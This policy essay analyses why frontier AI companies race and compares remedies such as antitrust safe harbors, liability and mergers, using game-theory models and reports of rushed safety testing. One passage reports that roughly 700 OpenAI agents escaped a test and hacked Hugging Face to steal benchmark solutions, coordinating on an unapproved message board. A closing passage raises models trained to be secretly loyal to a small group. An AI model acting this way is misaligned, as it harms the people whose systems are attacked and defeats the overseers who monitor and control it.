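# Reducing the race between AI companies without merging them

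## Why AI companies race each other

The companies that build the most capable AI models compete for customers, money and staff, and this competition can lead them to race. A company races when it moves faster, or takes less care, than it otherwise would because a rival may get there first. Companies can also compete without racing. For example, two companies can undercut each other's prices for years without either of them shortening a safety test. The difference matters for policy because competition also brings cheaper and better products, which few people want to give up to stop the racing.

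Racing is hard to observe because nobody can see what a company would have done without rivals. Most of the evidence is what executives and employees have written about their own motives, plus some decisions about timing. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) says the generative AI boom might have come later without the rivalry between those two companies.

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In late 2026, the leading American ones are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), and Google (Gemini). Meta and several Chinese companies also train large models.

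### Six pressures

The first-mover reward is the extra customers, revenue and influence that go to whoever releases a better model first. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, gives an idea of how large this reward can be. OpenAI had relied on ChatGPT subscriptions for growth, while Anthropic focused on software developers and their employers. Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI in revenue growth and valuation, mainly because of Claude Code, and OpenAI's sales staff now offer corporate customers bulk discounts, according to 凤凰网科技's *领先优势丧失、上市蒙阴影，OpenAI如何被Anthropic反超？* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting.

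OpenAI set off the boom and still lost the lead, which shows that the reward for coming first may not last. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI, pointed to research in which latecomers often did better than pioneers, partly because they could build on the pioneers' work. They limited their own analysis to cases where coming first brings at least a moderate advantage.

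AI companies are under pressure to show investors fast progress so that they can raise money for computing power. 凤凰网科技 reports that some of OpenAI's large investors have privately worried that it spends cash too quickly for its growth, and that others have invested in Anthropic as a hedge. Anthropic stressed its lead over OpenAI when it met prospective investors before its stock market listing, which gives it a reason to keep that lead. This doesn't prove that either company cut a safety test to please shareholders.

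Companies also need to look like the leader to hire and keep researchers. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes ever-growing pay packages, which reflect this pressure. But competition for researchers can push companies toward care as well as speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that when a candidate joins because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. They would presumably react the same way if researchers were leaving for a stronger model. Amodei concedes that his method works best for the company in front, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

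A company that distrusts its rivals believes that if it slowed down, a less careful competitor would win. Felstead quotes a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI as saying that even if one lab means well, others "can still cut corners to catch up", and this "pushes all to speed up". The belief drives a company to race whether or not it is true. Good evidence about what rivals are doing could therefore remove the distrust in principle, which is unusual among the six reasons companies race.

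A compounding lead is an advantage that grows by itself because a company's AI helps to build its next AI. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI demonstrated automated research tools that could do a week of a junior AI researcher's work, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Time* cover story. The first company to get such tools can use them to build better ones sooner, so a lead of a few months may widen, whereas an ordinary lead would erode. Askell and colleagues saw that this could weaken restraint. Companies that expect to deal with each other for years can reward a rival's care and punish its haste. If progress becomes very rapid, they face something closer to a single decisive round, and the threat of later punishment loses much of its force. A company that was already far ahead would have less need to trade safety for speed, but its rivals would have been racing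 for that position before then.

The last of the six is foreign competition, the pressure from developers in other countries, above all China, who are not bound by domestic rules. Amodei gives it as one reason not to stop AI development, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The argument serves the interests of a company that sells AI, but that is no reason to think it false. If it is correct, American companies would feel pressure to race even if they trusted one another completely.

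### Why a company seldom slows down alone

A company's leaders may prefer to go slower, but what they do depends on what they expect other companies to do. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that defecting serves its own interest. They use "cooperate" to mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety. Companies that do so can still compete over research and products as fiercely as before.

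Askell and colleagues reduce the choice to one inequality. Let p be the probability that a company assigns to its rival being careful. Let a be the company's expected payoff if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone cuts corners, and d if both do. Being careful is then rational when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

The six pressures affect different terms of this inequality. Distrust of rivals lowers p. The first-mover reward raises c, the prize for cutting corners while the rival does not, and lowers b, because the careful company comes second. Investors and researchers lower b further if they leave a company that has fallen behind. A compounding lead widens the gap between b and c. Foreign competition adds players who are not bound by any domestic agreement, and whose p may stay low whatever the domestic companies promise each other.

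A measure aimed at one pressure may leave the others untouched. If a company does better by cutting corners whether or not its rival is careful, no amount of trust makes care rational. An inspection scheme that only reassured each company about the others would then change nothing. Somebody would have to change the payoffs, for instance by fining companies that cut corners, though a fine from American regulators would leave a Chinese developer's choices roughly as they were. If each company does better by being careful when its rival is careful too, reliable information about rivals might be enough.

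The model is a simplification, as its authors point out. Real companies choose among levels of care, and they can take too little by accident if they misjudge a danger. A race to be first also doesn't always end badly. Drug makers gain from reaching the market early too, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have together raised the minimum level of safety.

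The pressure to race affects even Anthropic, which has always advertised its caution. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes a binary trigger in the company's earlier policy, which required it to stop training past a certain threshold of capability unless it could be certain of safety. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead"; PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* also quotes the remark.

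Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, gives a collective action problem as the reason for the change in policy. If one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The remaining commitments depend on Anthropic's rivals. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have contained the risk, it promises to match their precautions and to delay until it can. Racing is most likely between these two cases, when rivals are close and their precautions are weak or unknown, and there Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

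Companies sometimes slow down on their own. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to tighten security and improve alignment, roughly how well a model's behavior fits human intentions and values. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that investors always punish delay. It is less clear whether a company in second place could delay training in the same way. Anthropic was ahead at the time, and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Amodei indicated the company would not stand by while competitors passed it. He intended the delay to nudge the other companies toward a larger one.

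### How the matter became urgent in 2026

The compounding lead was mostly a hypothesis for years, but by September 2026 Amodei was describing it as already under way. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He worried that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

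His other reason was an accident. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They were trying to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI (2026) published a first account on July 21 and brought in outside investigators, including METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models. METR found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, far more than the one or two first assumed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had approved.

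The incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But Amodei thought that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that was just as badly aligned might be able to take over the entire internet. He also refused to treat the incident as one company's failure, because milder versions had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

The evidence that racing caused the incident is weak. OpenAI already had a tool that monitors its models' reasoning for signs of trouble. Staff had not switched it on because they underestimated what the models could do, 爱范儿 reports. Hurry may have contributed, but misjudgment alone explains the lapse just as well. Afterwards OpenAI paused the training of stronger models, a second example of a company slowing down unilaterally, though in unusual circumstances.

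In the same month, employees of the frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signers included Amodei, Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that each company and each country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

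Amodei went further in September and called for an actual slowdown, in three steps that need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, who check that it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for the others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expected legal obstacles here, and thought that some forms of coordination would need government support.
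3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

According to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favorably to Amodei's call for a slower race. Karpf agreed that an unregulated contest for market share and investors' money was "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", but he objected to letting the industry police itself. He also noted that Amodei ran Anthropic, the company that was winning the race. A general slowdown would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead, whatever Amodei's motives, so it matters who sets the pace and who checks it. Amodei partly conceded this when he turned to proposing legislation in November.

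### The remedies

The most drastic remedy is consolidation, which puts the leading domestic developers under one organization, private or governmental, so that no domestic rival remains to race against. Six lighter measures leave the companies separate:

- Legal cover for safety agreements, usually an antitrust safe harbor, lets competitors agree on precautions without fear of prosecution for collusion, so long as they meet set conditions.
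- In commitments brokered by government, officials get the companies to make similar promises at the same time.
- Common standards spell out what counts as adequate care, so that each company knows what to expect of the others.
- Required tests oblige every developer to examine a finished model for dangerous abilities or behavior before offering it to the public.
- Speed limits cap how fast AI capabilities, or the inputs that produce them, may grow.
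- Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause, and compulsory insurance makes them pay for part of the risk in advance.

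## How racing lowers safety: models and evidence

To work, each of these measures has to change what a company gains by taking less care over safety. A simple example with two companies shows which changes would be enough. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for real AI companies.

### A race between two companies

Two companies compete for a prize worth 100. If they take equal care, each wins half the time. If only one cuts care, it wins 70% of the time. Each company that cuts care also adds 4 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, which would cost both companies 200 each. The table gives a company's expected payoff.

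| | Rival takes care | Rival cuts care |
|---|---|---|
| Company takes care | 50 | 22 |
| Company cuts care | 62 | 34 |

If only one company cuts care, for example, it can expect to win 70 from the prize and lose 8 from disaster (a 4% chance of losing 200), which leaves 62. Its careful rival can expect to win 30 and lose the same 8, which leaves 22.

Cutting care raises a company's payoff by 12 whatever its rival does, so both companies cut. Each ends up with 34 instead of the 50 it would have had if both had taken care, and neither is more likely to win. In the inequality from the previous section, a is 50, b is 22, c is 62 and d is 34, so no degree of trust in the rival (p) makes taking care rational.

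The 12 is the difference between a gain of 20 (20 extra points of winning chance, on a prize of 100) and a loss of 8. Several changes would remove the temptation:

- An expected penalty above 12 would do it. If inspectors catch one offender in four, the fine itself has to exceed 48.
- So would a loss to the company of more than 500 in a disaster, because 4% of 500 is 20. Liability could raise the loss this far. A disaster may already cost the public much more than that, but the company's own calculation leaves the public's losses out.
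- A prize below 40 would make the extra winning chance worth less than 8.
- If cutting care added fewer than 8 points to the chance of winning, it would no longer pay. A speed limit might have this effect by leaving companies little to gain from haste.

Merging the companies removes the gain of 20, because the merged company wins the prize either way. A foreign competitor would restore some of that gain.

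In the example, each company's carelessness adds its own risk. Suppose instead that one careless company creates the whole 8% risk and a second adds nothing. A company with a careless rival then faces that risk whatever it does, so it gains 20 by cutting care and loses nothing, however bad the disaster would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that even an enormous catastrophe need not deter players in the race to artificial general intelligence if they would all share the catastrophe and the winner gains a sizeable advantage.

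Trust does matter in this version, though. If each company loses 300 in the disaster, a company with a careful rival gets 50 by taking care and only 46 by cutting it. Taking care is the better choice if the company puts the chance that its rival is careful above five in six. If the loss is 1,000, a chance of one in four is enough. An inspection scheme could therefore stop this race, even if it would have achieved nothing in the original example.

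### More teams and more information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built a more general model, with any number of teams and different assumptions about what the teams know. It has four main variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- s is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
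- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team's score is its skill, c, minus its level of safety precautions, s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 after any disaster, so e is how much a team loses when a rival succeeds instead. The parameter μ sets how much skill matters relative to precautions. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, but when it is small, a team can overtake more skilled rivals by skimping on safety.

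Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Teams could reach it gradually, each lowering its safety a little in response to the others. Some companies' written policies let them loosen safeguards if a rival has already done so. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, all teams choose the same safety level, s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, all teams choose complete safety.

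If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Weak teams therefore take the largest risks. The most capable team still wins, so the danger comes mainly from races where every team is weak.

If all capabilities are public, the leader lowers its safety to Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is the enmity between them. At that level, the runner-up no longer gains by undercutting the leader on safety. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. A leader that is far enough ahead can be completely safe.

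With μ set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Nobody knows the real values of μ and e, so the percentages aren't forecasts, but they show why extra teams usually increase the danger. A team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it has less to lose by taking safety risks. When capabilities are public, the leader's margin also tends to shrink as more teams join.

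As an exception, extra teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot (high μ), because they make a weak team less likely to win. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. Public information can also be safer than private information when both μ and enmity are low.

Armstrong and colleagues thought encouraging groups to merge was the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. Their result about information is a bigger problem for the lighter measures, since several of those would have companies reveal more to each other. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) qualify that result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They modelled states racing for a dangerous military technology and found that revealing rivals' capabilities leads states to compete less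 if the gap is wide, but gives them more reason to compete hard if they are close. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of victory. Publishing capabilities is therefore riskiest when the leading companies are nearly level and much depends on who comes first.

The results also depend on who suffers in a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster hurts every company equally. In the model of *To regulate or not* (2019), the careless developer itself bears the risk, so a company has a reason to take care even if its rivals don't.

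### Seeing a rival stop

A company might be able to see whether a rival has paused development even if it learns little about the rival's capability. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what would make such a pause possible.

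In one model, two companies advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced company's technology, and it ends when both have stopped. While the risk is low, each company keeps going whatever the other does. Once the risk is high enough, each prefers to stop if the other does too. That point comes when going a little further would raise profits by a smaller percentage than the chance of disaster it adds. For example, a month of progress that raised all future profits by 3% wouldn't be worth a 4% chance of losing everything.

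If both companies are rational, know this about each other, and see at once when the other stops, the race ends by that point at the latest, because a company that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too. The companies still develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. But in several of the versions that Fudenberg and Koh worked out, the latest point at which the race ends is close to where a monopolist would stop, so a merger would add little safety beyond what prompt observation already provides.

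Slow detection weakens this result. If each company learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may keep racing until disaster is certain. When detection is fast but not instant, they eventually stop, but each would rather stop second and waits for proof that the other has stopped. Under some further conditions, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay in detection.

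Distrust can also keep the race going. Fudenberg and Koh model two companies at a stage when both would prefer to stop together, but each thinks the other may be a type that never stops. With low trust, the race always ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the companies may stop immediately or race until disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring can backfire when trust is intermediate, because it means a company loses less by waiting for proof. Even faster detection solves this problem. An inspection scheme that adds only a little transparency could therefore prolong the race.

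In this model, a company that stops never restarts, but real pauses are rarely permanent. Anthropic's delay in November was for at least six weeks, and a rival that can start again next month is much less reassuring than one that has stopped for good.

### Measured effects in structural biology

Measuring how competition affects quality requires many similar projects that face different amounts of competition, and an objective way to score them. There are too few frontier AI developers for that. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) instead uses data from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Scientists who publish a structure first get most of the credit.

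Hill and Stein studied 20,434 newly solved protein structures. They scored the quality of each one on how finely the experiment had resolved the protein, how well the model fitted the data, and how many implausible angles it contained. They used facts known beforehand, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers about the protein, to predict how often other scientists would cite the work, and called this prediction the project's potential. High-potential structures (at the 90th percentile) were over 60% more likely than low-potential ones (at the 10th) to be in a race between teams. Scientists finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of these structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

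Important proteins might have lower-quality structures because they are harder to solve. Controlling for protein size, which predicts difficulty well, shrank the estimated effect on quality by only about 10%. Hill and Stein also compared other teams with structural-genomics groups, which are publicly funded to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so they have less reason to hurry. Important proteins should be equally hard for both kinds of team, so the remaining difference should come from competition. By this estimate, competition made scientists finish high-potential structures more than four months sooner and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations. On low-potential proteins, where there was little to race for, the two kinds of team produced structures of similar quality.

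They also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those told that another team was almost certainly working on the same project expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was unlikely. Planned checks fell by much less, about 3.4% on an index of six, though plans to repeat key experiments and run extra ones fell by between 5% and 10%. Respondents may have overstated how careful they would be. A larger survey, of 8,237 researchers in several fields, gave broadly similar results.

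Later scientists eventually closed about three-quarters of the quality gap, judging by the best version of each structure, although improving a structure usually meant starting the experiment again. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. AI is seriously different because its worst accidents might leave nobody able to try again.

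The rewards differ too. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that these races were not winner-take-all, since a team that lost was only 2.6% less likely to publish. Scientists rushed anyway. AI companies may have more at stake and so may rush more. But Hill and Stein expect their result on rushing to apply only where quality comes from steady work. That is partly true of safety testing, since testers with more time can look for more problems, but a company can also make up for lost time with more staff or automated tests. The result makes it more plausible that racing lowers safety in AI, but doesn't show by how much.

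### Shortened tests at AI companies

The most direct evidence about AI comes from press reports on how long companies tested particular models. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. According to a *Washington Post* report carried by the Sun Journal, testers compressed its evaluation for catastrophic risks into a single week, despite complaints from employees, to meet a date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the newspaper's three anonymous sources said.

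A member of the OpenAI team responsible for the tests, also anonymous, said a week had been enough but admitted that the schedule was "squeezed". Company leaders had agreed to release an earlier, tested version if anything alarming turned up. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners, and the company committed to allowing more time in future.

Less than a year later, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarizes the report, which cited eight people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for the newer o3. Its sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing,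 raises safety concerns* (2025), testers found some of GPT-4's worrying abilities only after two months. If so, a test lasting a few days could miss similar problems, unless testers have become much faster at finding them.

The evidence that rivals caused the hurry is better for o3 than for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o sources blamed a launch date, and a company without close rivals can also set a launch date and stick to it. Neither case shows that longer testing would have changed the decision to release, and OpenAI's employees had expected GPT-4o to pass. Both accounts concern one company and rely largely on anonymous sources. Reporters are more likely to hear about rushed tests, from unhappy staff, than about tests done at a normal pace, so the cases are weak evidence of how common rushed testing is.

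In August 2026, however, OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model to strengthen its security (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as background the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety framework. A delay in response to such evidence would fit Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which companies continue while the danger looks small relative to the profits and become more willing to stop as the danger grows. But political pressure may have contributed. The day before OpenAI announced the delay, a US senator had written to OpenAI and Anthropic demanding more information about their security practices. To separate the effect of rivals from these other causes, researchers would need to know how long each company tested each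 model, which planned tests it dropped, and what its competitors were about to release.

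## Merging the labs: what it stops and what it leaves

Merging the AI companies leaves them without domestic rivals, so it is a useful benchmark for the six lighter measures. A lighter measure is preferable if it reduces racing about as much as a merger would, or if a merger's side effects are bad enough to justify a smaller reduction.

### Forms and legal steps

The simplest form is a private merger, in which one frontier developer buys another. In the United States the main obstacle is the Clayton Act, which forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Any two leading developers would struggle to pass that test, so they would probably need an exemption from Congress to merge.

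*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists nationalization, public-private partnerships and government-led coalitions as ways a government project could start. It says a successful project would probably also have to prevent unauthorized development elsewhere, for example by absorbing friendly projects. If the government merged three developers and a fourth stayed out, the project would still have a domestic rival, so a merger also needs a licensing law or a ban.

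Taking over unwilling companies would be harder. The Defense Production Act gives the president broad authority to direct private industry for national defense, but Lawfare notes that the Act's powers of compulsion fit steel mills better than AI companies. The president can put certain contracts ahead of all others, as the Mercatus Center explains, but that doesn't transfer ownership. Congress last extended the Act through September 2026, so later orders depend on another renewal. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even in wartime. Seizing AI companies would probably need a new law too, and the Constitution would require the government to compensate the owners. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) put the value of Anthropic alone at $380 billion in February.

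Public ownership doesn't by itself merge the AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, considers these companies deeply dangerous and wants the American left to push for expropriating them. But a government could own every frontier developer and still let them race. It could also let them race if it held only partial stakes, which the US government was considering in June, according to Deutscher (2026) in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*.

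A joint venture could limit the merger to the most dangerous work. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, sketches a central project that would do only the main training of new models and test their safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at nearly all mental work.) Private companies would get access to models close to the best, adapt them and compete to sell them. Companies could join such a venture by contract, and the Defense Production Act allows some voluntary agreements that antitrust law would normally forbid.

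The venture could be international, which would take a treaty. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft of one in plain English. In October 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a similar idea to his staff as the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Under this plan, the main AI companies would merge or pool their research in a body like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and supply models to the participating countries, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). Altman preferred an international inspectorate. According to 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*, a Chinese summary of The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, he said either plan would need wide coordination and OpenAI could not give ground to competitors in the meantime.

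OpenAI once promised something close to a voluntary merger. In its 2018 charter, it pledged that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a rival was safe enough and close enough, and the charter left the details to case-by-case agreements. Such an agreement might have broken antitrust law. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) does not repeat the pledge. He expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that the company will no longer step aside.

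### The case for one project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for consolidation in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He presents it mainly as a forecast. He expects that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running some kind of project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, and that the leading companies will have "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merged into it. The researchers need not become government employees. He imagines a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government, which might deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing does.

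Aschenbrenner thinks the danger of theft is, in a sense, enough by itself to make the project necessary. He doubts that any private company can stop China's intelligence services if they make it their top priority to steal a model's weights, the files that contain the trained model. Stopping them would require extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, and physical protection for data centers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the same argument more bluntly, calling all the American frontier developers "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning infiltrated by the Chinese Communist Party.

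He also wants a proper chain of command. A chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He argues that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained armies for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies failed the first time they were tested.

Aschenbrenner argues that the United States may want to use part of its lead over China to solve safety problems. Separate companies could do this only if they coordinated, and some might refuse. He doubts that regulation would work quickly enough once AI was rapidly improving itself. Officials might have to decide whether ambiguous safety tests justified a three-month delay just as they learned that China had stolen the current model. He compares this to fighting a war. He isn't confident that a government project would cope, but he thinks startups would do worse.

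Much of this supports government involvement more than merging. Officials could guard several companies' data centers, and *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the federal government should treat the companies' security as its own responsibility. Congress could regulate the military use of several companies' models just as effectively as one company's. The argument about using a lead to pause is different, because it requires someone who can stop every team at once. A measure short of merging would also have to stop them all at once, and within weeks.

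Forethought doubts that a merger would make theft of the model weights less likely overall. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would also be a more tempting target, and attackers might strike before its defenses were ready. If it employed more people in more buildings than the separate companies would have, it could be easier to infiltrate. Davidson and Hadshar think a merger is more likely to keep the weights from weaker thieves, such as terrorist groups, than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive to try.

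*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for sharing the project in a partnership of allied governments and companies under American leadership. The partnership would be more secure than a private company. It would be less secure than a national project but would concentrate less power in one government.

### What happens to the six pressures

A complete merger ends the first-mover reward at home (the gain of 20 in the two-company example) and the distrust between the companies that merge. Forethought warns that teams within one project might still race each other, but their managers could at least order all of them to stop.

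How a merger affects investor pressure depends on who funds the merged project. Shareholders in a private monopoly would still want a return, though they could no longer threaten to back a domestic competitor. If Congress funded the project, it would have to impress politicians, who might be just as impatient, particularly if their goal was to beat China.

Recruiting pressure should weaken, since researchers would have no other frontier developer to join in their own country. But they would lose a way to reward companies for being careful. Amodei described how companies copy a rival's safety practices after losing candidates to it. Forethought lists other "races to the top" that a merger could end: competitors look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, and make safer products to the extent that customers want them and can tell the difference.

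After a merger, a compounding lead would remain, but no domestic competitor would fear being left behind. The lead might grow faster, since the project could use every company's chips. A compounding lead could also produce consolidation without a merger. In his talk to staff, Altman said it would be "terrible" if one company used self-improving AI to become so rich that it could deprive all the others of computing power.

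A merger may increase foreign competition. A bigger American lead would give the United States time to slow down later, and pooling chips might produce one. But Forethought gives several reasons why it might not:

- China might merge its own developers in response, or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from.
- The American project might become slow and bureaucratic, and come up with fewer new ideas.
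- A project that politicians had sold as a way to beat China would find it harder to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives an idea of what is at stake. Suppose three American teams and one Chinese team are racing, enmity (how much each minds losing) is 0.5, and μ (how much skill matters compared with precautions) is 1. Merging the American teams leaves two. If the race then becomes a contest between states, enmity might rise to 1. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

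| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teams, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 68% | 61% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

The merger helps a great deal if enmity stays the same. If enmity doubles, almost all of the benefit disappears, and when all capabilities are public, the race is slightly more dangerous than it was before the merger. The numbers are again only illustrative, and they were calculated as if the merged team were no more capable than a separate team. It would probably be stronger, since it would have everyone's staff and chips, and a large, visible lead would let it take more care.

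### What ordinary mergers do to research

Economists have studied how mergers affect how much research companies do. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) looked at drug projects that one pharmaceutical company had bought from another. Buyers were less likely to continue a project if it overlapped with their own products, especially if they faced little competition. The paper estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in its sample were "killer acquisitions", in which the buyer wanted to shut down a future competitor. *How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) found that patenting and research spending fell substantially after pharmaceutical mergers in Europe, both at the merged companies and at their rivals.

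Less research is a loss when the product is a medicine, but slower progress may be the purpose of an AI merger. These studies make it more believable that a private AI monopoly would slow down. They don't show that it would keep up its safety research. Managers who wanted to save money might decide they didn't need three safety teams working on similar problems.

The results apply less well to a government project, which has no existing product to protect and may have orders to go faster. The drug makers' rivals slowed down, but foreign rivals might not if their governments wanted them to catch up.

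### The costs

Forethought considers concentration of power the most serious drawback. A single project would control more resources than any one company does now, and few outsiders would have the expertise to expose its abuses. Without competitors, it would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, since a president can deal with one project more easily than with five. In the extreme case, a small group could use the project to seize power, perhaps by training its models to be secretly loyal to them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government if progress were fast enough.

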